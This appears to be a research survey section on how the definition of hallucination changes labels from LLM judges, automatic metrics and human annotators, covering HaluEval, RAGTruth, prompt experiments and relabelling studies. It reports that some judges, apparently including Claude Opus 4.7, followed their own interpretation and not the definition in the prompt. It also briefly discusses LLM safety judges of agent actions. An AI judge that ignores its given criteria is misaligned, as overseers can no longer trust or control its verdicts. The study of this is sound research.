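Valjakka and colleagues class these rules as versions of faithfulness, since they compare an answer only with the reference. That describes what the rules check against, but the answers they label as hallucinations are those worded differently from the reference. The full sentence about the Forth Bridge fails even though it is faithful and true, while the wrong date in the last row passes despite being neither.

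Chen and colleagues used word overlap only to find answers worth checking. They kept questions on which the largest of their three models scored below 0.1 for overlap with the reference answer, then had annotators compare the answers with the source passages. All of that model's answers to these questions would have counted as hallucinations under either cut-off, but the annotators found only 18.4% of them unfaithful. Some of the others may have been wrong but faithful to the passage.

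Other automatic rules compare meaning. One paper on Valjakka and colleagues' list converts the answer and the reference to lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and requires a similarity above 0.9. Another, by Farquhar and colleagues, asks GPT-4 whether a sentence-length answer means the same as the expected one. For longer biographies, they had GPT-4 split each text into claims, then judged by hand whether each claim was true. Their paper therefore tests short answers for agreement with a reference and long ones for factual correctness.

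### Errors inserted on purpose

Some creators avoid combining votes by writing the hallucinations themselves or having a model write them, so the label comes from the instruction. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) produced 30,000 hallucinated examples this way. For questions, ChatGPT received background knowledge and the right answer, along with an instruction to write a plausible but wrong one. In one case the right answer is U.S. Highway 60 and the hallucinated one is U.S. Highway 70. ChatGPT wrote two versions of each hallucinated answer using different methods, then picked the more convincing one.

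The instructions serve as the dataset's definition of hallucination, and they cover more than false statements. One of the four patterns for questions is an answer that is "too general or too specific", which would include "a highway in Kentucky" even though it is true. One of the three patterns for summaries is called "factual", a term Li and colleagues take from Cao and colleagues' work on additions that are true but unsupported.

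HaluEval also includes 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses, each labelled by a majority vote of three people. The annotators looked for unverifiable, non-factual or irrelevant content and found it in 19.5% of responses. The two parts of the dataset therefore define hallucination differently. Li and colleagues chose questions to which ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers, so 19.5% is not its usual rate.

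Creators insert errors partly because natural ones may be too rare or too similar. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a Korean finance benchmark, reports a trial of 808 ordinary responses from two leading models of 2024 and 2025. Only 35 contained contradictory, unverifiable or irrelevant content, too few for a balanced test.

Niu and colleagues expected artificial errors to differ substantially from natural ones, so they built RAGTruth from the latter. Chen and colleagues found evidence of this difference when they trained a detector separately on RAGTruth and on HaluEval, whose errors are artificial, and tested it on other examples from the same dataset. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations found with the share of flags that were right, was 0.996 on HaluEval and 0.671 on RAGTruth's questions. Some of the gap arises because HaluEval's passages are shorter and half its answers are hallucinated.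 But ChatGPT, without such training, had recognised HaluEval's question-answering errors with only 63% accuracy, so the trained detector had probably learned how ChatGPT writes when told to make something up.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on HaluEval. The detectors use a language model's internal activity as it reads a source and a response. The table gives the range of results across four language models. Each figure is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated text higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance.

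| Task | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.858–0.870 | 0.837–0.943 |
| Summarisation | 0.770–0.838 | 0.643–0.704 |
| Dialogue | Not in the dataset | 0.682–0.804 |

Detectors trained on RAGTruth were also good at detecting wrong answers in HaluEval. This may be because HaluEval's correct answers are short and add nothing, so a detector trained on faithfulness has little reason to flag them. The detectors did much worse on summaries, even though both datasets take news articles from the same collection. They had learned to find the faults that RAGTruth's annotators marked, which evidently did little to help them find the faults that ChatGPT was told to write.

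Detectors can perform poorly on a new dataset even without a switch between natural and inserted errors. *The HalluRAG Dataset* (2024) reports accuracies of only about 50% to 64% when detectors were trained on either RAGTruth or HalluRAG and tested on the other, and neither dataset relies on inserted errors. Performance can also drop between two datasets of inserted errors. In *Teaching with Lies* (2025), a detector trained on medical questions had an F1 score of 0.627 on HaluEval, against 0.793 for one trained on HaluEval itself.

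A detector may also do well on its own dataset without learning much about hallucination. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, noticed that most RAGTruth responses written from restaurant data contain hallucinations. They tested a rule that flagged every response written from restaurant data and no others. It scored 0.71 on the scale used in the table above, nearly as high as a leading method's 0.73. When they trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on another question-answering dataset, most scored close to chance.

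Training on inserted errors can still help a detector find natural ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes a detector trained only on hallucinations inserted into scientific peer reviews. Among 1,161 real reviews, the detector found all 20 hallucinations that annotators had identified. It also wrongly flagged about 250 reviews, 22.1% of those without a hallucination.

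## What happens when only the judge's definition is changed

Valjakka and colleagues gave seven LLM judges the same 900 answers to factual questions twice, changing only the definition of hallucination. This isolates the effect of the definition, which comparing two datasets can't do because they usually also differ in their texts, annotators and voting rules.

### The answers and the human labels

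The study used about 100 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions; HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts; and TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions. Three small open-weight models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question.

One annotator labelled all 900 answers under the factual rule, looking up only the claims that the reference answer didn't settle. By these labels, 401 answers contained a hallucination and 499 were acceptable. About 30% of the TriviaQA and TruthfulQA answers contained hallucinations, compared with 72% for HotpotQA.

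A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271 of them (kappa 0.808), so two people can apply this rule fairly consistently. The second annotator's labels served only to measure reliability, and every judge's score depends on agreement with the first annotator.

### The three prompts

Each judge labelled the answers under three prompts.

- The *faithfulness prompt* is short. It defines a hallucination as "any claim that is not supported by, or contradicted by, the reference answer", and forbids the judge to use outside knowledge.
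- The *factual prompt* counts only claims that contradict the reference, contradict each other or get a specific detail wrong, such as a name or date. It states that a detail's absence from the reference doesn't make it a hallucination, and it includes a decision tree.
- The *extended factual prompt* adds a branch for questions whose reference answer is itself a refusal, such as "I have no comment". Any confident, specific answer to such a question counts as a hallucination.

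The decision tree in the factual prompt works as follows.

1. If the answer matches the reference, label it a hallucination only if it adds a detail that is false or contradicts the reference.
2. If it doesn't match, check whether the main answer conflicts with the reference. If it does, label it a hallucination.
3. If there is no conflict and the model has refused to answer or expressed uncertainty, pass it.
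4. Otherwise, label it a hallucination only if it includes a specific false detail.

One question is which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". A model gave the right city and added that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. Under the faithfulness prompt the answer is a hallucination, but under the factual prompt it passes at the first step.

### How far the labels moved

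The table shows each judge's kappa with the human labels, first under the faithfulness prompt and then under the factual one.

| Judge | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 → 0.779 | 0.240 → 0.766 | 0.021 → 0.619 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 → 0.756 | 0.498 → 0.770 | 0.194 → 0.626 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.536 → 0.655 | 0.592 → 0.686 | 0.389 → 0.601 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 → 0.764 | 0.740 → 0.764 | 0.693 → 0.706 |
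| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567 → 0.591 | 0.463 → 0.623 | 0.378 → 0.496 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 → 0.483 | 0.376 → 0.607 | 0.213 → 0.428 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 → 0.303 | 0.227 → 0.470 | 0.278 → 0.218 |

Agreement rose in 19 of the 21 cases. The most extreme change was for GPT-5.4 judging Mistral's answers. Under the faithfulness prompt, it flagged 297 of the 300 answers, so its labels gave almost no information about which ones the annotator would reject. Under the factual prompt, its kappa was 0.619.

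Valjakka and colleagues also broke down the results for GPT-5-mini by dataset. Agreement rose on all three datasets, but for answers from Llama and Gemma it rose least on HotpotQA. This makes sense because most HotpotQA answers were wrong, and both definitions count a wrong answer as a hallucination.

Adding up the errors across the three sets of answers shows what each judge gained and lost.

| Judge | Acceptable answers flagged, of 499 | Hallucinations missed, of 401 |
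|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 |

Under the factual prompt, every judge flagged fewer acceptable answers but missed more hallucinations. A judge that flags any claim missing from the reference will catch a false date simply because the date isn't there. Under the factual definition, the judge has to identify the date as false.

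Llama-3-8B handled this worst. It missed 260 of the 401 hallucinations under the factual prompt, and its kappa fell on two of the three sets of answers, one of which it had written itself. Valjakka and colleagues also gave every judge six easy test cases, including a correct answer with a true addition and one with a false addition, and all seven judges, Llama-3-8B included, labelled all six correctly. They attribute Llama's result to the difficulty of applying the rule to realistic answers. A better definition therefore doesn't guarantee better labels if the judge is weak.

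The extended prompt did not consistently improve kappa. Kappa was higher than with the factual prompt in 6 of the 21 cases and lower in the other 15. For GPT-5-mini, the only judge with a published significance test for this comparison, none of the three differences was statistically significant.

### The same wording, read differently

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, both leading models at the time, were given the same faithfulness prompt. GPT-5.4 flagged 76% of the acceptable answers and Claude flagged 17%. On Mistral's answers alone, a researcher would have reported a hallucination rate of 99% using GPT-5.4 and 54% using Claude.

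GPT-5.4 seems to have taken the definition more literally. A judge allowed to use only the reference has no grounds for accepting that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. Claude accepted most true additions. It may have used outside knowledge despite the instruction, or ignored extra details when the main answer was right. The labels don't show which explanation is correct, and Valjakka and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

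Claude's labels had a higher kappa with the human ones under this prompt because it seems to have applied something like the factual rule whichever definition it was given. That doesn't make it the better judge, since a company that wanted to catch every unsupported statement might well prefer GPT-5.4.

Other work finds that judges fill in or replace the definitions they receive. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a judge has to settle on one interpretation of an ambiguous criterion, even when the rubric is fairly detailed. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), which examines instructions for labelling text, finds that models can differ in how they resolve a judgement that the instructions leave unstated. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that LLM evaluators mix up separate measures of quality. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*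 (2025) cites evidence that judges often follow their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt.

Replacing the judge can change what counts as a hallucination in practice, even if nobody edits the prompt. Upgrading a benchmark's judge to a newer model could cause a jump in reported hallucinations when the answers haven't changed.

### Separating the definition from the layout

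The factual prompt differs from the faithfulness prompt in more than its definition. It is longer, and it has explicit rules and a decision tree. Any of these might have helped the judges.

To check, Valjakka and colleagues wrote two more prompts. One gives the faithfulness definition with rules and a decision tree, and the other gives the factual definition in a few lines. The short factual prompt includes the sentence "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true." GPT-5-mini then labelled all 900 answers with each of the four prompts. The table shows its kappa with the human labels.

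| | Short prompt | Prompt with rules and decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness definition | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factual definition | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Changing the definition raised kappa by 0.305 with the short prompts and by 0.434 with the longer ones. It also changed the labels of 30% and 34% of the answers, respectively. Adding the decision tree to the factual definition changed only 4% of the labels, and the small gain in kappa could be due to chance.

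Adding a decision tree to the faithfulness definition lowered agreement. GPT-5-mini flagged 317 acceptable answers with the tree and 266 without it. The extra rules probably made the judge apply the faithfulness definition more strictly, which moved its labels further from those of an annotator who was using a different definition.

This is good evidence that the definition matters more than the layout, at least for GPT-5-mini, the only one of the seven judges included in this test. Claude would have been the most interesting to add, because a more explicit faithfulness prompt might have made it flag the additions it had accepted.

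Both faithfulness prompts also ban outside knowledge, and neither factual prompt does. A judge can't easily apply the factual definition under such a ban, so the experiment changes both the definition and the evidence the judge can use.

### Removing the extra details

If true additions cause the false alarms, deleting the additions should stop the alarms. Valjakka and colleagues tested this on 140 answers that both annotators had accepted. GPT-5.6 Sol cut each answer down to its essential part. It could delete words but not add, reorder or rewrite any. Human checkers rejected two of the shortened answers because they no longer gave the same answer to the question, which left 138.

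The average answer length fell from 48 words to 16. Using the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the full answers (52.9%) but only 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). It stopped flagging 45 answers, including the one about the River Yarra, and began flagging 4 others.

The additions therefore caused more than half of these false alarms. Many of the additions were not facts an encyclopedia would contain. For example, one model replied to a question about gun ownership by explaining that it was an AI assistant with no personal opinions. Such remarks are also missing from the reference answer, so a strict judge has reason to flag them.

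The 32 answers that GPT-5-mini still flagged are harder to explain. The checkers confirmed only that the main answer was intact, so some may still contain part of their additions. In others, GPT-5-mini may have treated a rewording as a different claim.

### Errors of the automatic rules

Valjakka and colleagues compared the same human labels with the automatic rules that many detector tests use, including ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference, and BERTScore, which compares the meaning of the words numerically. They also used an entailment model, which is trained to predict whether one text follows from another and flags an answer if it predicts that the answer doesn't follow from the reference.

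| Method | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, tuned cut-off | 0.353 | 0.473 | 0.385 |
| BERTScore, tuned cut-off | 0.318 | 0.486 | 0.394 |
| Entailment, standard cut-off | 0.053 | 0.025 | 0.049 |
| Entailment, best possible cut-off | 0.380 | 0.217 | 0.395 |

At its standard cut-off, the entailment model flagged 468 of the 499 acceptable answers and missed only 6 hallucinations. A labeller who applied the faithfulness definition with no leniency would get roughly the same result, because a reference such as "Melbourne" can hardly establish a whole sentence about the Yarra, let alone one about Victoria.

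The tuned figures for ROUGE-L and BERTScore are generous because the researchers chose each cut-off using human labels for other answers from the same model. Most published tests have no such labels and use a fixed cut-off. For ROUGE-L, the best cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the 0.3 and 0.5 used in earlier papers. They had to be this low because the answers were long, and extra words lower even a correct answer's score.

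Lowering the cut-off lets more hallucinations pass. After tuning, about three-quarters of ROUGE-L's errors were hallucinations that it passed. No cut-off can separate a false answer from a long, correct one with the same overlap.

### How much the experiment explains

Agreement rose partly because the human labels follow the factual rule, and Valjakka and colleagues wrote the factual prompt to match the annotators' instructions. If the human labels had followed the faithfulness rule, GPT-5.4 might have agreed with them more often under the first prompt than under the second.

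Nobody labelled the answers by hand under the faithfulness rule, so we can't check whether GPT-5.4 applied it well or simply flagged nearly everything. The "false alarms" are errors only by the factual standard. The study also doesn't show that the factual rule is better, and Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries and answers based on documents.

The human labels have weaknesses too. Almost all the results depend on one person's decisions, with no adjudication. Annotators were allowed to use AI tools to help check facts, though not as the only basis for a label, and there is no record of how often they did. If they used them often, the human labels and the judges' labels may share some mistakes, which would inflate their agreement.

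GPT-5-mini changed its label on about 30% of the answers when only the definition differed between two short prompts. This change doesn't depend on the human labels, and it shows that definitions can cause a great deal of disagreement.

Even within this study, the share of disagreement that definitions account for depends on the judge. GPT-5.4 disagreed with the annotator on 385 answers under the faithfulness prompt and 123 under the factual one, a fall of about two-thirds. On the same answers and with the same two definitions, Claude's disagreements fell from 127 to 112, or about 12%.

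The share would also differ in other datasets. These answers were long and chatty while the references were short, so the two rules had many chances to give different labels. The gap may be smaller for summaries, which labellers check against a whole article.

Some disagreement remained after the definitions matched. Under the factual prompt, even the three closest judges disagreed with the annotator on 12% to 14% of the answers. The two annotators, who also shared a rule, disagreed on just under 10% of the 300 answers that both labelled.

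The remaining disagreements were concentrated in long answers. The same three judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of the shortest answers (up to 32 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word) and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of at least 96 tokens. They disagreed slightly more often on the 258 answers that were cut off when the model reached its length limit. The second annotator's agreement with the first also fell on these unfinished answers, though by less, from a kappa of 0.83 to 0.75.

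A long answer contains more claims, so a person or a judge has more chances to miss an error. It may also contain more borderline statements. This experiment can't separate these two explanations, neither of which involves a difference in the written definition.

### Other experiments that change a judge's instructions

*PRISM* (2026), which presents a method for recovering a model's instructions from its internal activity, reports a similar gain from a change in the opposite direction. Its judge decided whether a recovered set of instructions contained hallucinations, and at first its kappa with the human labels was 0.441. The researchers revised the prompt to more explicitly penalise unsupported additions, such as extra goals and conditions, and kappa rose to 0.705. The stricter prompt presumably helped because the human labels were strict. The researchers seem to have revised the prompt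 after seeing its results on the same labels, so part of the gain may not carry over to new cases.

The closest parallel outside hallucination research concerns the safety of AI agents. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave five LLM judges records of agents' actions and asked whether each was safe under a strict policy and under a lenient one that covered the same risks. Depending on the judge, 32% to 71% of the verdicts changed. Of the 516 changes, 515 were from unsafe under the strict policy to safe under the lenient one, as expected.

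Those percentages would probably be lower for ordinary records. Weng and colleagues drew their sample from ASSEBench, a dataset introduced in *AgentAuditor* (2025) that has human labels under both a strict and a lenient standard for the same 1,476 records. The two labels differ for only about 10% of those records, but Weng and colleagues deliberately made such cases half of their sample. The hallucination experiment lacks double labels of this kind, which would let researchers check each judge against people using the same definition.

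Weng and colleagues also rewrote policies without changing their meaning, and three annotators confirmed that each rewrite was equivalent. Moving the exceptions to the start of the policy had the largest effect. The share of verdicts that changed was up to 9.1 percentage points higher than when a judge repeated the same task. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge they tested, it was no higher. They conclude that judges respond about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones, but their figures don't support this well, since the real change affected several times as many verdicts for every judge.

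In two other experiments, judges often did not follow a change in their instructions. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026) used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with doctors' criteria for assessing the responses. They reversed the meaning of a criterion and kept the response the same, so the verdict should also have reversed. It reversed for only 16.8% of one model's responses and 32.2% of another's. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and although the researchers checked them by hand, some may not have been exact opposites.

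The judge in that experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, was also used in the hallucination study. There it flagged 631 of the 900 answers under the faithfulness prompt but only 374 under the factual one. A general inability to respond to instructions therefore can't explain why it failed to follow the reversed criteria.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tried an even more unnatural change. They asked open-weight models to sort political texts into categories, but attached each definition to the wrong category name, as if "march" had the definition of "rally". In their main test, the model followed the new definitions for only 3% to 13% of the texts, depending on the dataset, and the original meanings for 21% to 56%. It chose some other category for most of the rest.

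These results are compatible if judges follow a new definition more readily when it matches a meaning they already know. Faithfulness and factual correctness are both established meanings of "hallucination", and a safety policy can plausibly be strict or lenient. Defining "march" to mean a rally, however, conflicts with what the model has learned about the word. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* that models often relied on their own understanding of a label, especially in general tasks, while definitions helped more in specialised ones. The judge's strength may also matter, since the two experiments where judges were least likely to follow the new definition relied mainly on small models.

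Judges use the criteria they receive, though imperfectly. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that removing the evaluation criteria from the prompt lowered agreement with human scores more than removing the reference answer did. Worked examples can also reinforce a definition. When Mishra and colleagues added them to the prompt, the models followed the reassigned definitions much more often if the examples were relabeled to match those definitions than if they kept their original labels.

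## Different definitions or missed errors: what reviews of disputed labels show

Changing a judge's definition changes many of its labels, but that doesn't show why the labels in existing datasets conflict. The annotators may have defined hallucination differently, or they may have missed errors. Several teams have looked for the cause by having texts with conflicting labels judged again.

Atasoy and colleagues compared the published labels for news summaries in SummEval and QAGS-C with labels from GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three labels matched for 84.75% of the summaries in SummEval and 82.55% of those in QAGS-C. Two of the researchers then reviewed the first 100 disputed summaries from SummEval and all 41 from QAGS-C. Judging separately, they agreed on 83% of the SummEval cases and 87.8% of the QAGS-C cases, and they discussed the rest.

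When both models disagreed with the dataset, the reviewers agreed with the models for 87.3% of the SummEval summaries and 71.4% of the QAGS-C summaries. Whether this is strong evidence that the annotators had missed errors depends largely on which label the models proposed. The table shows how often the reviewers accepted a label that contradicted the dataset.

| Who opposed the dataset | Label they proposed | SummEval | QAGS-C |
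|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | Hallucination | 34 of 34 | 9 of 10 |
| Both models | No hallucination | 21 of 29 | 6 of 11 |
| One model | Hallucination | 22 of 27 | 7 of 7 |
| One model | No hallucination | 1 of 10 | 0 of 13 |

Errors that the dataset's annotators missed could explain why the reviewers accepted 43 of the 44 hallucinations that both models reported. Missed errors can't explain why the dataset labelled 27 summaries as hallucinations when both models and the reviewers found no hallucinations in them. Some of the SummEval labels may record only one expert's slight doubt.

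The procedure also favoured the models. If the two reviewers still disagreed after discussion, a majority of five votes decided the final label, with one vote each for the dataset, the two models and the two reviewers. So when both models opposed the dataset and the reviewers were split, the models' label always won by three votes to two. Atasoy and colleagues don't report how many cases the vote decided.

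They estimate that three-way agreement on SummEval would rise to about 92% with corrected labels. The estimate assumes the other 142 disputed summaries would turn out like the 100 they reviewed, which were the first in the list and not a random sample.

### Do differing definitions explain the conflicts?

Atasoy and colleagues suspect that differing definitions partly explain the conflicts. They think GPT-5 Mini may apply a narrow definition of hallucination and Gemini a broader one.

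Both models received the same one-sentence definition, yet they gave different labels to about 6% of the SummEval summaries and 8.5% of those in QAGS-C. The written definition can't explain those differences, but the models may have interpreted it differently, as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 seem to have done in the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues.

The two models disagreed on 57 of the reviewed summaries, and Gemini was the one that reported a hallucination in 50 of these. Gemini may have used a broader definition, or GPT-5 Mini may have missed errors. The reviewers upheld 44 of Gemini's 50 reports, which fits missed errors, unless the reviewers shared Gemini's broader definition. The researchers had also switched off the models' extended reasoning or set it to the minimum, which makes oversights more likely.

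Disagreements caused by different definitions should cluster on certain kinds of claim, but Atasoy and colleagues report no particular pattern in the cases where the models disagreed with the dataset's labels. This is only weak evidence against their own suggestion that definitions differ, because they don't describe sorting the claims by type.

The reviewers' decisions don't show whether the disputed labels came from different definitions or missed errors either. The reviewers had no guidelines beyond the models' prompt and relied on their own definitions of hallucination, so they may have overturned some labels because they had a stricter standard. To separate these cases from missed errors, the researchers would have needed to give reviewers different definitions. They didn't, so their suggestion is plausible but untested.

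### The influence of a model's reasons

The reviewers saw each model's explanation and the exact words it had flagged, but they saw the dataset's label without an explanation. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the reviewers' decisions.

Arguments written by a model can change people's judgements even without new evidence. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how plausible answers to everyday questions were. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the answer was "bedroom". GPT-4o's argument against this answer was that people in many households share a bedroom.

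Arguments against an answer lowered its average rating by 0.94 points on one set of questions and 0.76 on the other, compared with ratings from people who saw no argument. Arguments in favour barely changed the overall average. They raised the ratings of wrong answers by nearly half a point but lowered those of right ones, perhaps because defending an obviously right answer makes people doubt it.

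People labelling text also follow a model's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), the overlap between annotators' labels and GPT-4's rose by 40% or more when the annotators could see what GPT-4 had chosen.

The reviewers of the news summaries behaved much like Palta and colleagues' raters. When models disagreed with the dataset's labels, the reviewers accepted 72 of the 78 hallucination labels the models proposed, but only 28 of the 63 clean labels. Perhaps the models' objections to the summaries persuaded the reviewers, or perhaps those objections were usually right. News summaries leave less room for persuasion than questions about plausibility, because a reviewer can check an objection against the article. But an objection to a debatable paraphrase is harder to check, so a confident explanation might well sway the reviewer.

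### Reviewers who didn't see the labels

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) checked the labels in four datasets from TRUE, a collection whose labels Honovich and colleagues had converted to yes or no. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 labelled 160 texts from each dataset using four differently worded prompts, and the researchers averaged the results. Two of the researchers then independently judged the texts on which the models and the dataset conflicted, without seeing the original labels or the models' labels.

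| Dataset | Kind of text | Models opposed the label | Reviewers found the label wrong | Lower bound for the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | News summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | Claims about Wikipedia text | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

Across the four datasets, Nahum and colleagues' reviewers sided with the models in a little under half of the conflicts. Atasoy and colleagues' reviewers did so in 83% of the cases where both models disagreed with the dataset's label. Hiding the labels may explain some of that gap, but Nahum and colleagues also used older models and different texts. When their models were more than 95% confident, their reviewers sided with the models over two-thirds of the time.

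A wrong label can be a false alarm rather than a missed error. Of the labels that the reviewers corrected, 58% changed from inconsistent to consistent because the reviewers couldn't find the supposed error. For example, the dataset labelled "She is the nominee in 2016" inconsistent with a source text that described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The other 42% look like missed errors. In one, a boy had driven a tractor as a taxi for drunk friends, and a summary claimed that police saw the boy "driving a taxi on a night taxi".

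Some of the corrections may also reflect a change of definition. PAWS's annotators judged whether two sentences were paraphrases. A sentence that leaves out a detail can be supported by a longer one without being a paraphrase of it, so a reviewer checking for support could change a label that was right for the original question.

The reviewers' discussions are better evidence of missed errors. They agreed on 75.7% of the texts before discussion (kappa 0.486) and 93.2% afterwards (kappa 0.851). Of the changes, 69.3% were from consistent to inconsistent, where one reviewer had found a fault that the other hadn't. Both reviewers were researchers familiar with the guidelines, but the texts were difficult and they often needed each other to point out an inconsistency. Discussion can also change a person's standard, but a large shift is less likely between two people who had worked from the same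 guidelines.

Giving annotators the same definition does little good if they don't read carefully. Nahum and colleagues also hired crowd workers and gave them a written definition of factual consistency that ruled out unsupported information. Three workers judged each of 400 texts, and their kappa was only 0.07. Of the texts that all three passed, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and final labels. The researchers had already rejected about half of the submitted work for faults such as copied explanations.

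### Errors in medical answers

Medical answers are harder to check than summaries because the labeller has to know or find out what is true. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) studied 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students training for medical careers and AI researchers checked the answers section by section for factual errors. They agreed on 85% of their paired judgements, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15. Annotators unanimously reported an error in only 6 of the 1,741 sections that contained claims and had at least two annotators.

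GPT-5 then looked for errors in the same sections. Cecil and Freedman sent 834 sections for review, mostly because the annotators disagreed or because GPT-5 reported an error that none of them had marked. At least one medical expert and one fact-checker reviewed each section. The medical experts found errors in 692 sections and disagreed among themselves on another 22. The fact-checkers found errors in 596 and disagreed among themselves on another 66.

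An individual annotator had found only about a fifth of the errors identified in these reviews. When annotators reported an error, the medical experts upheld it 87% of the time and the fact-checkers 75%. Annotators who often let errors through but seldom report false ones seem more likely to be overlooking errors than to be using a much broader definition.

The results for different groups of annotators also suggest that some errors were missed through oversight or lack of research. By the medical experts' standard, medical professionals found 12% of the errors, students 22% and AI researchers 37%. The students and researchers had to consult at least one source for each answer, but the professionals could rely on what they already knew. The groups didn't label the same sections, so the comparison is rough.

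Different instructions explain why annotators accepted some of the errors. Under their guidelines, checking references wasn't part of the task, and the section labels had no category for missing information. The medical experts were instructed to count a reference to a nonexistent publication as a minor error. Of the 692 sections in which the experts found an error, 21% had a comment about citations and 22% had one about missing information. Annotators who accepted those faults may have been following their guidelines. However, 51% had a comment about other medical information, such as symptoms or treatments, which the annotators were supposed to check.

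The wording of the review also makes some of the experts' decisions hard to interpret. The experts knew that some earlier reviewers had reported problems. Those who at first found no error, or felt they needed to do more research, were instructed to consider the earlier comments, assume they were correct, and answer again. The share of judgements that reported an error rose from 65% to 85%, but an expert who changed an answer may have meant only that the section would be wrong *if* the comment were right. The 65% may be too high as well, since experts could go back and revise their first answers.

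Some of the changes clearly corrected mistakes. One chatbot listed Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools, and a medical expert saw nothing wrong. GPT-5 noted in a comment that ulcerative colitis doesn't usually cause greasy stools because it is limited to the colon. The expert replied, "I was initially wrong", and explained why the comment was correct, without changing their idea of what counts as an error.

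### When the reviewers disagree

The medical experts also disagreed with one another. Two experts reviewed each of 114 sections and agreed on 81% of them. They both found an error in 90 sections and no error in 2. They found errors so often that chance agreement was about 80%, which is why alpha was only 0.05. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 67% of the sections they both reviewed.

These reviewers were all told to look for factual errors, so the disagreement didn't arise because some were told to judge faithfulness and others factual correctness. One chatbot answer stated that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, an infection spread by ticks, can cause long-term fatigue in teenagers. A medical expert accepted this, but a fact-checker found no evidence for it and rejected it as a fabrication, an option the fact-checkers' questionnaire offered for claims without evidence. In practice, the fact-checker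 was checking whether the medical literature supported the claim, which is close to a faithfulness rule with that literature as the source.

Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that their study can't separate simple mistakes from true disagreement. A second review by the same expert might have shown whether a label was a mistake, but different experts did the repeat reviews.

Cecil and Freedman also tested a medical dataset, MedExpert. GPT-5 reported errors in 65 sections that the original annotators had passed, and medical experts upheld 51 of these reports, or 78%. Some of the errors could apparently cause harm, such as a false claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test that takes fluid from around a fetus. Others were minor, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during the procedure. MedExpert's annotators had focused on errors that could harm patients, so they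 may have noticed some of the minor ones and decided not to count them. Cecil and Freedman therefore warn against treating the 78% as an audit of MedExpert by its own rules.

The experts also rejected some of the errors that MedExpert's annotators had reported, finding no error in 27 of the 59 reviewed sections that the annotators had labelled wrong and GPT-5 had passed. If the review had covered only the additional errors GPT-5 reported, the annotators would have seemed only to have missed errors through carelessness.

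### Mislabelled or ambiguous

None of these reviews gave ambiguous texts their own category, but *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) did. The study used 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, with each claim paired with a document that might support it. Four LLMs checked the claims. If a model disagreed with the dataset's label, another LLM assessed the model's reasoning on three criteria. The researchers inspected the 344 claims for which the reasoning passed all three.

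Two researchers read each model's reasoning and judged whether it was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable. When neither found anything debatable, they counted the dataset's label as wrong if both judged the reasoning correct, and the model as wrong if both judged it incorrect. They counted all other cases as ambiguous, unless a second check revealed a mistake by one of the researchers.

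| Result | Claims | Share of those inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% |
| Dataset's label wrong | 117 | 34% |
| Model wrong | 68 | 20% |

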